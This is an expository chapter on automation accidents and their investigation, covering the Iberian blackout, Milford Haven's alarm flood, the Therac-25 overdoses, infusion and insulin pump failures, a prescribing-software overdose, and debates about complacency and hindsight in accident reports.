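In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage had twice begun to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. From 12:32, while the voltage was still within limits, large solar and wind plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 megawatts. Spanish rules had these plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that when the plants produced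 less, they also absorbed less reactive power, so the voltage rose further.

Then the automatic disconnections began. Generators and transformers have protective devices that cut them off when the voltage is high enough to damage them. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing for journalists, gives three main steps:

| Time | Generation lost | Where |
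|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts | Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts | Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |

Each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and triggered the next disconnection. Two seconds after the last one, the Iberian grid began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:24 its last link to France had disconnected.

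Protective devices have to disconnect equipment at some voltage, or it may be destroyed, but the panel criticized many of them for doing so too early. Some had thresholds below the limits in the rules, and some acted instantly, without the short delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its main grid to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The usual ceiling elsewhere in Europe was 420 kilovolts.

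The grid's last defence, a load-shedding system, was also automatic. When there is too little generation, the frequency of the current falls, and the system cuts off some customers to restore the balance. It worked as designed in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because its designers had prepared for a shortage of power and the problem was excess voltage. Cutting off customers can even raise the voltage, since it leaves the lines more lightly loaded. Uber's car at Tempe and the A320 at Warsaw also met situations outside their design.

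In one respect the grid had too little automation. Spain's operators had to manually connect shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. Minutes earlier, they had disconnected some of these coils when the swings took the voltage too low. At 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the coils' capacity was connected, and the operators did not have time to connect the rest. The panel wants the coils to switch automatically and generators to respond to voltage wherever possible. Its simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

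These findings give little support to blaming inattentive operators, and they do not show that renewable energy was at fault. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, points out that neither an excess of renewables nor a lack of inertia (the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators) caused the collapse. The way the solar and wind plants controlled voltage did contribute, but it can be changed without closing them.

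The panel also found similarities to a grid failure in south-east Europe in 2024, and its first recommendations extend two from that investigation. It proposed that grid companies examine every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, so that they find bad settings before a cascade exposes them. Power Magazine notes that the recommendations are voluntary and that the panel has no mandate to follow them up.

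### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

The Iberian grid collapsed too quickly for anyone to intervene. Operators at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had about five hours to act, but their alarm system did little to help them use that time.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a thunderstorm disturbed several of the refinery's units. In one, a valve that should have let liquid out of a distillation column was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Operators kept pumping liquid into the column. The excess eventually reached the flare system, which burns off waste gas and is not meant to carry large amounts of liquid. A pipe there broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded at 1:23 p.m. The explosion injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

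In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. This is an alarm flood, meaning more alarms than an operator can read and act on in the time available. Even if the two had divided the alarms perfectly, each would have had less than five seconds to read an alarm, decide what it meant and respond. The designers had also given high priority to 87 per cent of the alarms, so the ranking was of little use in choosing between them.

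*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), adds that no screen gave an overview of the process. An overview might have shown liquid entering the column and none leaving, which would have exposed the false valve reading. Someone switching between detailed screens can easily miss such a mismatch.

The alarm flood was only one of the causes. The company had modified the flare system without assessing the consequences, maintenance had been poor, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. An early shutdown would have helped more than reading the alarms faster at the peak of the flood.

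### The 2003 blackout: an alarm system that went silent

Soon after 2:14 p.m. on 14 August 2003, the alarm software stopped working in the Ohio control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company. The operators received no message about the failure and assumed that no alarms meant no trouble.

Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut down. Neighbouring companies telephoned about problems on the grid, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarms and were slow to believe the callers. The company's computer staff had restarted a failed server, but they did not tell the control room about the failure, and the restart did not restore the alarms. Soon after 4 p.m. the failures spread beyond Ohio, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

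An American and Canadian task force found other causes, including overgrown trees and weak supervision by the regional grid coordinator. The alarm software's silence mattered because operators lost the hour or more in which they could still have cut off some customers near Cleveland to save the wider grid. The officers of the Royal Majesty had also taken a silent alarm to mean that nothing was wrong.

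Operators could not have detected this fault by watching the alarm list more closely. The remedy is a separate device that receives a regular signal from the alarm software and sounds an alarm when the signal stops. In a railway track circuit, too, a missing signal is taken as a sign of danger.

### What alarm standards ask for

Lessons from the Milford Haven refinery accident informed general standards for alarms. In its summary of the accident, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends that every alarm have a documented response, and that a plant have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor. This would rule out many existing alarms, which give the operator information but require no action.

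In 1999 EEMUA, a British association of equipment users, said that an operator should receive no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. Under a later American standard, ISA-18.2, an alarm flood begins when there are more than ten alarms in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, each operator's share was equivalent to 125 alarms in ten minutes.

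These thresholds are based largely on control-room surveys and engineers' judgement, so they are better as a warning than as a precise limit. They are also much easier to meet on a quiet day than during an upset, when one fault can set off dozens of alarms in downstream equipment. Software can hide these secondary alarms, but its designers must then predict which ones an operator will not need. If they are wrong, the software can hide an alarm that matters, as the Washington Metro's software could by deleting unanswered alarms.

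### Robots: the danger inside the fence

In factories, the person at risk is often next to the machine. A traditional industrial robot is a powerful arm that repeats a programmed movement. It works inside a fenced area, called a cell, because it usually cannot detect a person in its way. Nobody needs to enter the cell during normal production, but when something jams, a worker may have to go in to clear it, and that is when the robot is dangerous.

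In 1984 a worker at an American die-casting plant, where machines force molten metal into moulds, entered a robot's cell without shutting off the power. The moving back of the robot trapped him against a fixed pole and killed him. CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985), a report from the US public health agency, observed that the barrier round the cell was better at preventing accidental entry than deliberate entry. People watching a robot naturally look at its working end, and neither he nor his colleagues seem to have recognised that the robot could crush someone against the pole.

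*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) gives the best count of such deaths. Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the descriptions in a national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read each case to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power made contact with the victim. At least 24 happened during maintenance, and where the description gave the type of maintenance, it was usually clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

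Layne thinks 41 is probably too low, because some descriptions were short and may not have contained any of his search words. *OSHA in the age of robotics*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN, reports that an earlier NIOSH search found 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015. The two figures cover nearly the same years, so the searches must have used different rules for what to include. Both figures are small compared with the thousands of Americans who die at work each year, and we can infer little from them about the risk per robot or per hour of maintenance.

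The cases Layne describes suggest why maintenance is so dangerous. A stopped robot may be switched off or waiting for a signal, and the two can look the same. One worker died when an accidentally tripped light sensor set a robotic platform moving. Another was removing debris from a driverless forklift when it started up again and crushed him. In such cases the repair may supply the signal. These accidents resemble mode confusion, but the short descriptions do not record what the victims believed.

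Guarding and lockout address the problem directly. A guard keeps people away from a robot that can move, and an interlock on the gate stops the robot if someone opens it. In lockout, a worker cuts off the power before entering and locks the switch with a personal padlock so that nobody else can restart the robot. Unlike a warning, the lock does not require anyone to judge correctly whether the robot is off. Layne considers guarding and lockout together the most effective way to prevent deaths from traditional robots.

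Lockout takes time, however, so workers who clear several jams in a shift have a reason to skip it. Some faults also appear only while the robot has power, so technicians need a slow-speed setting and a hand-held switch that stops the robot when they let go. Reducing jams would also help, because people would have fewer reasons to enter the robot's work area.

Fences are less useful for newer robots that share a workspace with people. These robots need to detect a person or limit the force of a collision. Detecting a whole body may not be enough, and *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries reported to the American workplace safety regulator, calls for systems that can detect individual limbs and for measures to prevent finger amputations.

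## Health care investigations: radiation machines, drug pumps and prescribing software

Radiation machines and drug pumps have to act on a person's body, so patients can't be kept away from them as workers can be fenced off from a factory robot. Hospital automation also calculates and checks doses, as when a doctor orders a drug on a computer or a nurse scans a bar code, and helps with diagnosis, for example by marking a possible tumour on a scan. Patients can rarely check any of this. Most are already ill, so an injury from a machine may look like part of the disease.

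### Therac-25: software in place of interlocks

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

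The machine produced a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, it aimed the beam at the patient, and magnets spread it to a safe strength. For deeper tumours, it fired the beam at a target that turned the electrons into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened these out. The filter absorbed so much that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. A turntable rotated the equipment for each mode into the beam. It also had a third position, with a mirror for aiming a light at the patient while the beam was off. The main danger was that the high-current beam used for X-rays might come on with the turntable in the wrong position.

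An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. On the Therac-25, AECL relied largely on software, which one programmer had written over several years, partly from older code. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

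### A maker that ruled out overdoses

The first known victim, a 61-year-old woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt a "red-hot sensation" during treatment in June 1985 and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said this was not possible. About two weeks later, the hospital's physicist saw a matching red patch on her back, as though the burn had gone through her. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads (the unit of absorbed radiation then in use), compared with about 200 in a typical treatment. He asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading them, and its engineers said it could not.

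Seven weeks later, in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P" for "proceed" four times, as was standard procedure, and the same thing happened each time. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads. The patient died of her cancer that November, but the radiation had damaged her hip so badly that she would have needed a hip replacement had she lived.

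AECL could not reproduce the fault but blamed a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It modified the design and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Canada's radiation regulator wanted every dose fault to end the treatment, so that operators could not continue by pressing a key. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. A consultant to the Hamilton clinic recommended a separate sensor for the turntable, but AECL did not fit one.

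In December 1985, a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip. The staff considered many causes and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the pattern. AECL wrote to them that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it had investigated the Hamilton injury only months before. The claimed 100,000-fold improvement in safety was unfounded, but it helped to hide the accident. The hospital's physicist later explained that it was part of the reason the staff had ruled out an overdose.

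### Tyler: an edit in under eight seconds

On 21 March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, was preparing a man for 180 rads of electron treatment. She typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, moved the cursor up to change it to "e", and hit the return key several times to keep the other values. AECL had added this shortcut because operators complained that data entry took too long. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

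Leveson and Turner trace the fault through the software as follows:

1. When the operator first reached the bottom of the screen, the program treated her entries as complete. It began to set the machine's magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds.
2. Within those eight seconds, she went back, corrected the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen. The routine that set the magnets checked for edits only at the start, so it missed the correction.
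3. A separate routine controlled the turntable. It used the corrected entry and chose the position for electrons.
4. No part of the program checked that the beam and the turntable matched, so the beam came on at X-ray strength without the X-ray equipment in its path.

A slower typist would not have triggered the fault. This helps explain why the machine had treated more than 500 patients in Tyler without a serious accident, and why the fault appeared with a practised operator.

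The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The display showed a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors that measured it. The operator took this for one of the machine's many harmless stops and pressed "P" to proceed. The patient, who felt as though someone had poured hot coffee on his back, was getting up to find help when the beam struck him again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The patient died five months later.

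Like the operators at Three Mile Island, she responded sensibly to a false indication, so it would be hard to call this over-reliance. Her instructors had taught her that the machine had "so many safety mechanisms" that an overdose was virtually impossible, and the display indicated too little radiation. Stops were also routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days.

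AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction and suggested an electrical fault. An independent firm found none, and the hospital started using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made and corrected the same slip. The beam hit another man on the side of the face, and he died within three weeks.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service. The operator remembered exactly what she had typed, and she and Hager practised until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL reproduced it only after Hager explained that the editing had to be fast.

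The Therac-20 had the same programming error. Students at the University of Chicago trained on one, and its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class began. The physicist there found that the students' unusual ways of editing set off the error, but the hardware kept the beam from turning on. This is strong evidence that the missing interlocks mattered more than the operator's typing or the unclear messages. A clear message might have spared the first Tyler patient a second dose, but the first had already done enormous damage.

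### A second fault, and the return of the interlocks

AECL's immediate response to the Tyler accidents was to tell clinics by letter to remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape over its contacts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger.

In January 1987, while AECL was still working on a full correction, a different error caused an overdose in Yakima. The program checked the turntable only when a counter was above zero. It added one to the counter on each pass through the setup routine, but the counter could hold only 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. An operator pressed "set" just as the counter returned to zero, and the program skipped the check while the mirror was still in the beam's path. The patient should have received 86 rads and may have received 8,000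 to 10,000. He already had terminal cancer, and died in April from complications related to the overdose.

The FDA and the Canadian authorities then had AECL advise clinics to stop using the machine for routine treatment. The final corrections, in July 1987, included an independent sensor for the turntable and a circuit that cut the beam after a single excessive pulse, whatever the software did. AECL also replaced the cryptic messages and removed the one-key restart after dose faults. An FDA official wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software error, but was confident that the new protections would prevent a catastrophe.

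### Danielle McCray: the wrong concentration

The Therac-25 failed to apply a correct entry. A drug pump can also kill a patient while working exactly as programmed, if someone has entered the wrong settings.

In 2000, Danielle McCray, a healthy 19-year-old American, gave birth by caesarean section. For her pain, the doctor ordered morphine from a patient-controlled pump, which gives a dose when the patient presses a button. The order allowed 2-milligram doses at least six minutes apart, up to 30 milligrams in four hours. The pump controlled only the volume of liquid, so someone had to enter the drug's concentration for it to convert milligrams to millilitres.

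The hospital stocked cassettes of 1 and 5 milligrams per millilitre. The weaker one had run out, so the nurse used the stronger, but very probably left the pump set for the weaker. The error multiplied every dose by five:

| | Volume | Morphine according to the pump | Morphine if the cassette was at full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dose | 2 ml | 2 mg | 10 mg |
| Four-hour limit | 30 ml | 30 mg | 150 mg |
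| Liquid gone from the cassette at the autopsy | 23 ml | 23 mg | 115 mg |

The four-hour limit gave no protection, because it now equalled the entire 30-millilitre cassette. On the ward, another nurse confirmed that the dose, interval and limit on the pump matched the order. She did not check the concentration setting, and had no key to open the pump and read the cassette's label. Later, a nurse found McCray snoring loudly and could not wake her. The pump showed that McCray had received 20 milligrams, but she had probably received about 100. The nurse thought McCray's pulse and breathing were acceptable and did nothing more, and half an hour later McCray had no pulse.

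The programming error is an inference, though a good one. The hospital kept the pump in service, so the pump's record of recent events was lost. Tests on 75 of the hospital's 76 pumps found no fault, and nobody could find the other one. A laboratory measured the leftover morphine at 3.8 milligrams per millilitre instead of 5. That would put the dose nearer 87 milligrams, and it means tampering is possible. Even so, a fivefold error explains the gap between the pump's display and the high level of morphine in her blood better than any other cause investigators considered.

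The nurse who set the pump had programmed such pumps at least 50 times a year since 1996, so inexperience is an unlikely explanation. The design made the mistake easy because the factory settings showed 1 milligram per millilitre first, and the user had to move past that value to reach 5. In several other deaths, someone had probably also accepted the first value on the screen.

Doctors disagreed about the remedy. A contributor to APSF (2000), a newsletter on safety in anaesthesia, argued that even well-trained, attentive people make mistakes, and that training cannot make up for poor design. After McCray's case appeared in a medical journal, others replied that the main lesson was the need for a well-trained nurse at the bedside. Her death supports both views. A better screen would probably have prevented the error, but the inability to wake a young woman was also a warning sign, whatever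 the pump showed.

### How many similar deaths?

Researchers who studied the McCray case searched for other deaths from programming errors with the same model. They found between five and eight from 1988 to 2000, including hers. The total was uncertain because some anonymous reports might have described the same deaths.

Hospitals report only a small share of such accidents. Earlier studies of medical harm in general had put the share at between 1.2 and 7.7 per cent, so the researchers divided the known deaths by these rates. Five deaths at the higher rate imply about 65, and eight at the lower rate imply about 667. The range is wide mainly because the two reporting rates differ more than sixfold. Even 65 could be too high if hospitals report deaths more readily than lesser injuries. The estimates could also be too low, because hospitals cannot report deaths that nobody connected with the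 pump.

The manufacturer said that more than 22 million patients had used the pump, which gives a risk of death between 1 in 338,800 and 1 in 33,000. A later study of 82,698 patients at one hospital, whose abstract appears on IVTeam, found device-related errors in fewer than 0.2 per cent and no deaths. The study does little to narrow the range, because a group of that size would be expected to have only two or three deaths even at the highest estimated risk.

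After reviewing 69 incidents with patient-controlled pumps, the US veterans' hospitals recommended models with a built-in monitor of exhaled carbon dioxide, which shows whether the patient is breathing properly. According to Wong (2011), writing for a patient-safety group, the hospitals judged that the monitor could have prevented more than 60 per cent of the harmful events. Such a monitor can detect an overdose whatever its cause. Some newer pumps instead read the drug's strength from a bar code, which removes the error that probably killed McCray but does not help if the order is wrong.

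### San Francisco: a wrong order that passed every check

In 2013 a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave 16-year-old Pablo Garcia about 39 antibiotic tablets instead of one. Robert Wachter, a senior doctor at UCSF, made the error the core of his book *The Digital Doctor* and later discussed it in an interview (UCSF, 2015).

The doctor who wrote the order meant 160 milligrams, or one tablet. But the order screen was set to milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and she did not notice. The computer multiplied 160 by the boy's weight of 38.6 kilograms and got 6,176 milligrams, or 38½ tablets. It showed overdose warnings to the doctor and then the pharmacist, and both dismissed them. Such warnings appeared constantly, and most were of little importance.

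A robot then packed the tablets. Nicholas Carr writes on his blog Rough Type that a pharmacist or technician would almost certainly have noticed that something was wrong. This seems right, since a person would have had to count out the tablets by hand.

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, thought the dose was large. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) recounts that she considered asking the head nurse, who was busy, and scanned the bar code instead. The scan confirmed the number of tablets. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

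Each step made the order look more trustworthy to the next person, although most of the steps compared it only with itself:

| Step | What the system compared | What it could not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Dose calculation | The number, the unit and the boy's weight | That the doctor had meant a different unit |
| Overdose warning | The dose and a normal maximum | Nothing relevant, but users could dismiss it |
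| Packing robot | The tablets and the order | That the order was wrong |
| Bar-code scan | The tablets, the patient and the order | That the order was wrong |

The warning was the only check that used independent information, and the only one that people could skip with a click. Levitt's decision is an example of automation bias, but she had reasons besides the scan to trust the order, because a doctor and a pharmacist had also approved it. According to MDedge, everyone involved carried out the order as it appeared in the electronic record.

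A maximum dose that no single user could override would have worked like an interlock. It would need an exception for the rare patient who requires an extreme dose, perhaps with a second doctor's approval. The case is well known because the hospital, the staff, the boy and his mother all agreed to its publication. Skeptical Scalpel (2015) praised them for this in *The downsides of automating health care*, a doctor's commentary.

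### Insulin pumps that set their own doses

Many people with diabetes now wear automated insulin delivery systems day and night. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and software adjusts the flow of insulin from a pump. This is a control loop like those in a chemical plant, but the person using it may be asleep. Too much insulin can make blood glucose dangerously low, and too little for several hours can make it dangerously high.

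The largest recent case involves the Tandem Mobi, a small American insulin pump. Some of these pumps falsely detect a blockage in the tubing, sound an alarm and stop delivering insulin until the user responds. By 28 October 2026 the manufacturer had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), and the FDA put the recall in its most serious class. Unlike a train, which is usually safe when it stops for a false alarm, an insulin pump becomes unsafe if it stops for too long.

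An earlier software fault in the same model made the pump report a motor failure and shut down. It affected more than 17,700 pumps, with four serious injuries reported, according to Mugglehead's *FDA issues recall notice for Tandem Mobi insulin pumps*.

In other recalls, the fault was in the automatic dosing:

- In February 2025, Tandem began to correct software that could misjudge the trend in a user's glucose after a gap in the sensor data, and so deliver too much or too little insulin. The FDA gave the cause as a change in software design.
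- That August it began a recall covering 122,958 pumps that might give an unexpected automatic dose when paired with a certain sensor, according to RegDataLab, a site that republishes FDA data.
- In March 2026, Beta Bionics recalled software for 1,080 of its iLet pumps. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump* (2026) explains that a delayed sensor reading could switch the pump to a simpler mode, in which it no longer corrected high or low glucose unless the user entered a blood test. The agency attributed this to poor control of software changes.

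Like the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver, the iLet kept operating with less information after losing its signal. All three recalls concerned software, and in two of them the FDA traced the fault to a change. An update can therefore introduce a hazard into a pump that had been working well.

An automated pump can injure patients because of a mechanical fault rather than a fault in its automation. According to the FDA, Insulet had reported 476 serious injuries with its Omnipod 5 by 17 April 2026. A tear in the tubing inside some of the devices, described in Express Scripts' *Medical Device Correction for Omnipod 5 Pods*, caused the injuries, and the dosing software was not at fault.

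For all these pumps, the manufacturer and the regulator agree that a defect exists. The injury totals are less certain because they count harm that companies have linked to a defect, and nobody has published a reconstruction of each case like those for train crashes.

### Surgical navigation: what the lawsuits allege

The evidence is much weaker for the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent added machine learning to the system to identify anatomy and plot a path between two points. A Reuters investigation, carried by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), found that the FDA received eight reports about the system in about three years before the change and at least 100 in the four years after it. The later reports described at least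 ten injuries, mostly with claims that the system had shown an instrument in the wrong place.

Two patients are suing in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. Both had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. One suit also claims that Acclarent accepted an accuracy of only 80 per cent for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link. Reuters could not verify the claims, partly because a court order keeps key records secret.

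The FDA has not publicly attributed any of these injuries to the AI. The rise in reports is a good reason to investigate, but hospitals may have used the system more often after 2021, and several reports can describe one event. To determine whether the AI caused injuries, investigators would need to know how many operations used the system and what it displayed when each injury occurred.

At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one, and that some of the others were data display problems. That may well be correct, but the company was judging its own product and did not fully explain each incident.

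Software that advises a doctor is harder to investigate than a pump, because the doctor may have ignored the advice or might have made the same decision without it. Experiments can distinguish these possibilities better than accident reports can.

Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, Tuoi Tre News reports. Of the recalls, 43 per cent came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Most AI devices reach the American market without tests on patients, because the maker can point to a similar product already on sale, even one without AI. The Therac-25 also needed only this kind of clearance, although its software had taken over work from hardware. The FDA now has fewer specialists to examine such changes. One unit lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025, although the government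 says its standards are as rigorous as before.

### Why medical accidents are harder to reconstruct

The United States has no equivalent of the NTSB for medical accidents. Hospitals hold internal inquiries, manufacturers examine their own devices and report to the FDA, and the FDA can demand corrections. Much of what the public knows comes from outside these channels. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that the Therac-25 accidents were never officially investigated. The researchers who studied McCray's death learned of it from the press and obtained her records through a freedom of information request. England set up a national body to investigate health care safety in 2017, but its remit covers much more than devices.

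Medical accidents are also less noticeable than crashes. They usually harm one person at a time, in different hospitals, and each hospital may think its case is unique. Therac-25 users learned about the other overdoses mostly by talking to one another. It is easy to attribute the harm to the patient's illness, and lawsuits often end in private settlements.

Evidence also disappears quickly. In Marietta, the Therac-25's printout was switched off, so there was no record of the treatment. *PCA Overdose*, a case study from the US government health agency AHRQ, describes a patient who died after a suspected overdose from a pain pump. There was no autopsy, and nobody established how the overdose had happened. The expert who reviewed the case had found this to be common.

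The law has improved somewhat since the Therac-25 accidents, when manufacturers had to report serious injuries to the FDA but hospitals did not. A 1989 study by Congress's auditors found that the FDA learned of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, but reporting an accident does not preserve the evidence. After McCray's death, the researchers recommended that hospitals secure the room and equipment at once, before anyone uses the machine again and overwrites its memory.

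## What accident reports and incident counts can and cannot show

A good investigation can establish how one automation accident happened. It is much weaker evidence of how often such accidents happen, or of whether the automation prevents more harm than it causes, because investigators start with cases where harm occurred.

### What one investigation can establish

Investigators can be most certain about physical mechanisms, because someone can reproduce the failure, and the explanation then no longer depends on anyone's memory. The faulty track circuit at Fort Totten failed again when technicians tested it in the middle, and a physicist and an operator in Tyler learned to produce the Therac-25's fault at will.

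Investigators can also identify a missing safeguard, but they can seldom prove that it would have worked. The Therac accidents are an exception, because an older model had the same programming error but its hardware kept the beam off. More often, the claim that a safeguard would have worked is a judgement, like the FAA's view of the missing amber light in the Everglades crash.

Investigators find it even harder to establish why people acted as they did, partly because they already know the outcome. *Perspectives on Human Error* gives an example from 1947, when investigators blamed a series of American military crashes on the pilots because the aircraft could fly, other pilots flew them successfully, and the instruments had shown the necessary information. The psychologists Fitts and Jones then studied how pilots used those cockpits and found that the layout of instruments and controls repeatedly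 led them to make the same mistakes.

In its report on the San Antonio crash, in which a driver using Ford's hands-free system hit a stopped car, the NTSB tried to allow for hindsight. It noted that drivers don't expect a stopped car on a nearly empty motorway. It also cited a laboratory study in which people watching brief clips of driving missed 57 per cent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 per cent of the clips contained a hazard. The board still thought the driver had enough time to react, partly because a woman ahead of him had seen the same car and changed lanes. Checking what other people did in the same place is a good guard against hindsight, although here the evidence came from only one witness.

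Accident reports are also a selective sample, because investigators mostly choose accidents that killed someone or involved a new technology, and rarely write reports on failures that a person caught. Few people outside the Washington Metro would have heard of the two operators who braked in time near Rosslyn if nine people had not died at Fort Totten four years later. We therefore can't use a collection of accident reports to estimate what fraction of failures people catch.

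The causes in a report also depend on who is looking. In 1995 an American Airlines 757 was approaching Cali, Colombia, and its crew wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. The pilot typed "R" into the flight computer, which took this to mean Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed. Sheridan and Nadler (2006), in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, list seven explanations for that turn, which they took from Leveson:

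- The captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot.
- The pilot carried out the turn without verifying where it led.
- The chart and the computer used different codes for Rozo.
- The computer did not indicate that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest.
- The airline had not warned its crews about duplicate codes.
- The company that supplied both the charts and the computer's data had not told airlines how they differed.
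- No worldwide standard covered such databases.

All seven can be true at once. An airline's disciplinary panel might stop after the second, and an engineer would probably start with the fourth. The NTSB's job is to recommend improvements, so it has good reason to look for causes that a company or regulator can fix.

### The dispute over complacency

Hindsight is most misleading when the supposed cause is a state of mind. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They objected that citing complacency replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure. They also thought that no evidence could refute the idea, and that people applied it to situations it was never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to study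 what people do and spend less time inferring what was in their minds.

In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) argued that a model by the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey, which links complacency to attention and lost situation awareness, is circular. Complacency is used to explain why a crew missed a problem, but the evidence that they were complacent is that they missed it. Dekker also worried more broadly about blame, since "complacent" sounds like a character fault and can draw attention away from a display that hid the problem.

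Some official definitions of complacency deserve criticism. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) quotes the one from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which begins with "self-satisfaction", a state that nobody can measure from a pilot's written report.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that a large body of experiments supported such concepts, and that researchers could measure them separately from the performance they were meant to explain. Two years later Parasuraman and Manzey defined complacency as checking the automation less often than some standard requires, with a visible drop in performance. The definition needs a standard because, as Moray and Inagaki had pointed out in 2000, someone who checks exactly as often as the machine's reliability warrants will still sometimes miss a rare failure.

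Psychologists have also tried to measure a tendency towards complacency with a 20-item questionnaire. In one experiment that Gawron describes, 40 students watched an automated system for failures, and those with high scores did worse, which gives the concept some support. But the high scorers also did worse at a manual tracking task, and the scores correlated strongly (0.71) with a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as missing road signs. The scale may partly measure general carelessness.

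The San Antonio crash is a good test of the two positions because a camera recorded where the driver was looking. The NTSB inferred over-reliance and complacency from his very short looks at the road, two earlier warnings that he was looking away, and signs that he understood the system's limits. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies to the looks and warnings, because they show only the inattention that complacency is supposed to explain. His understanding of the system is no better as evidence, because the board could equally have inferred over-reliance if he had misunderstood it, and it is hard to think of a finding that would have ruled complacency out.

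Parasuraman and Manzey's definition works better here, but the result depends on which standard is applied. NHTSA's guidelines for in-car screens allow glances of up to two seconds, and the driver's last three were each shorter. However, he exceeded Euro NCAP's limit on the total time spent looking away. That limit suits the task better, but exceeding it establishes only that he was inattentive. To attribute his inattention to the automation, investigators would have needed to know how often he looked at the screen when driving manually on similar roads.

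In most such cases, the dispute would probably not change the remedy much, because a camera that adds up short glances would help whatever the driver was thinking.

### Thirty-eight failures in one table

Single cases are weak evidence, so some researchers collect many and count their causes. Sheridan and Nadler did this for NASA, which wanted lessons for a new air traffic system. They summarised 38 failures, although their abstract gives 37. Twenty involved aircraft or air traffic, and the rest included failures in spacecraft, chemical plants and hospitals.

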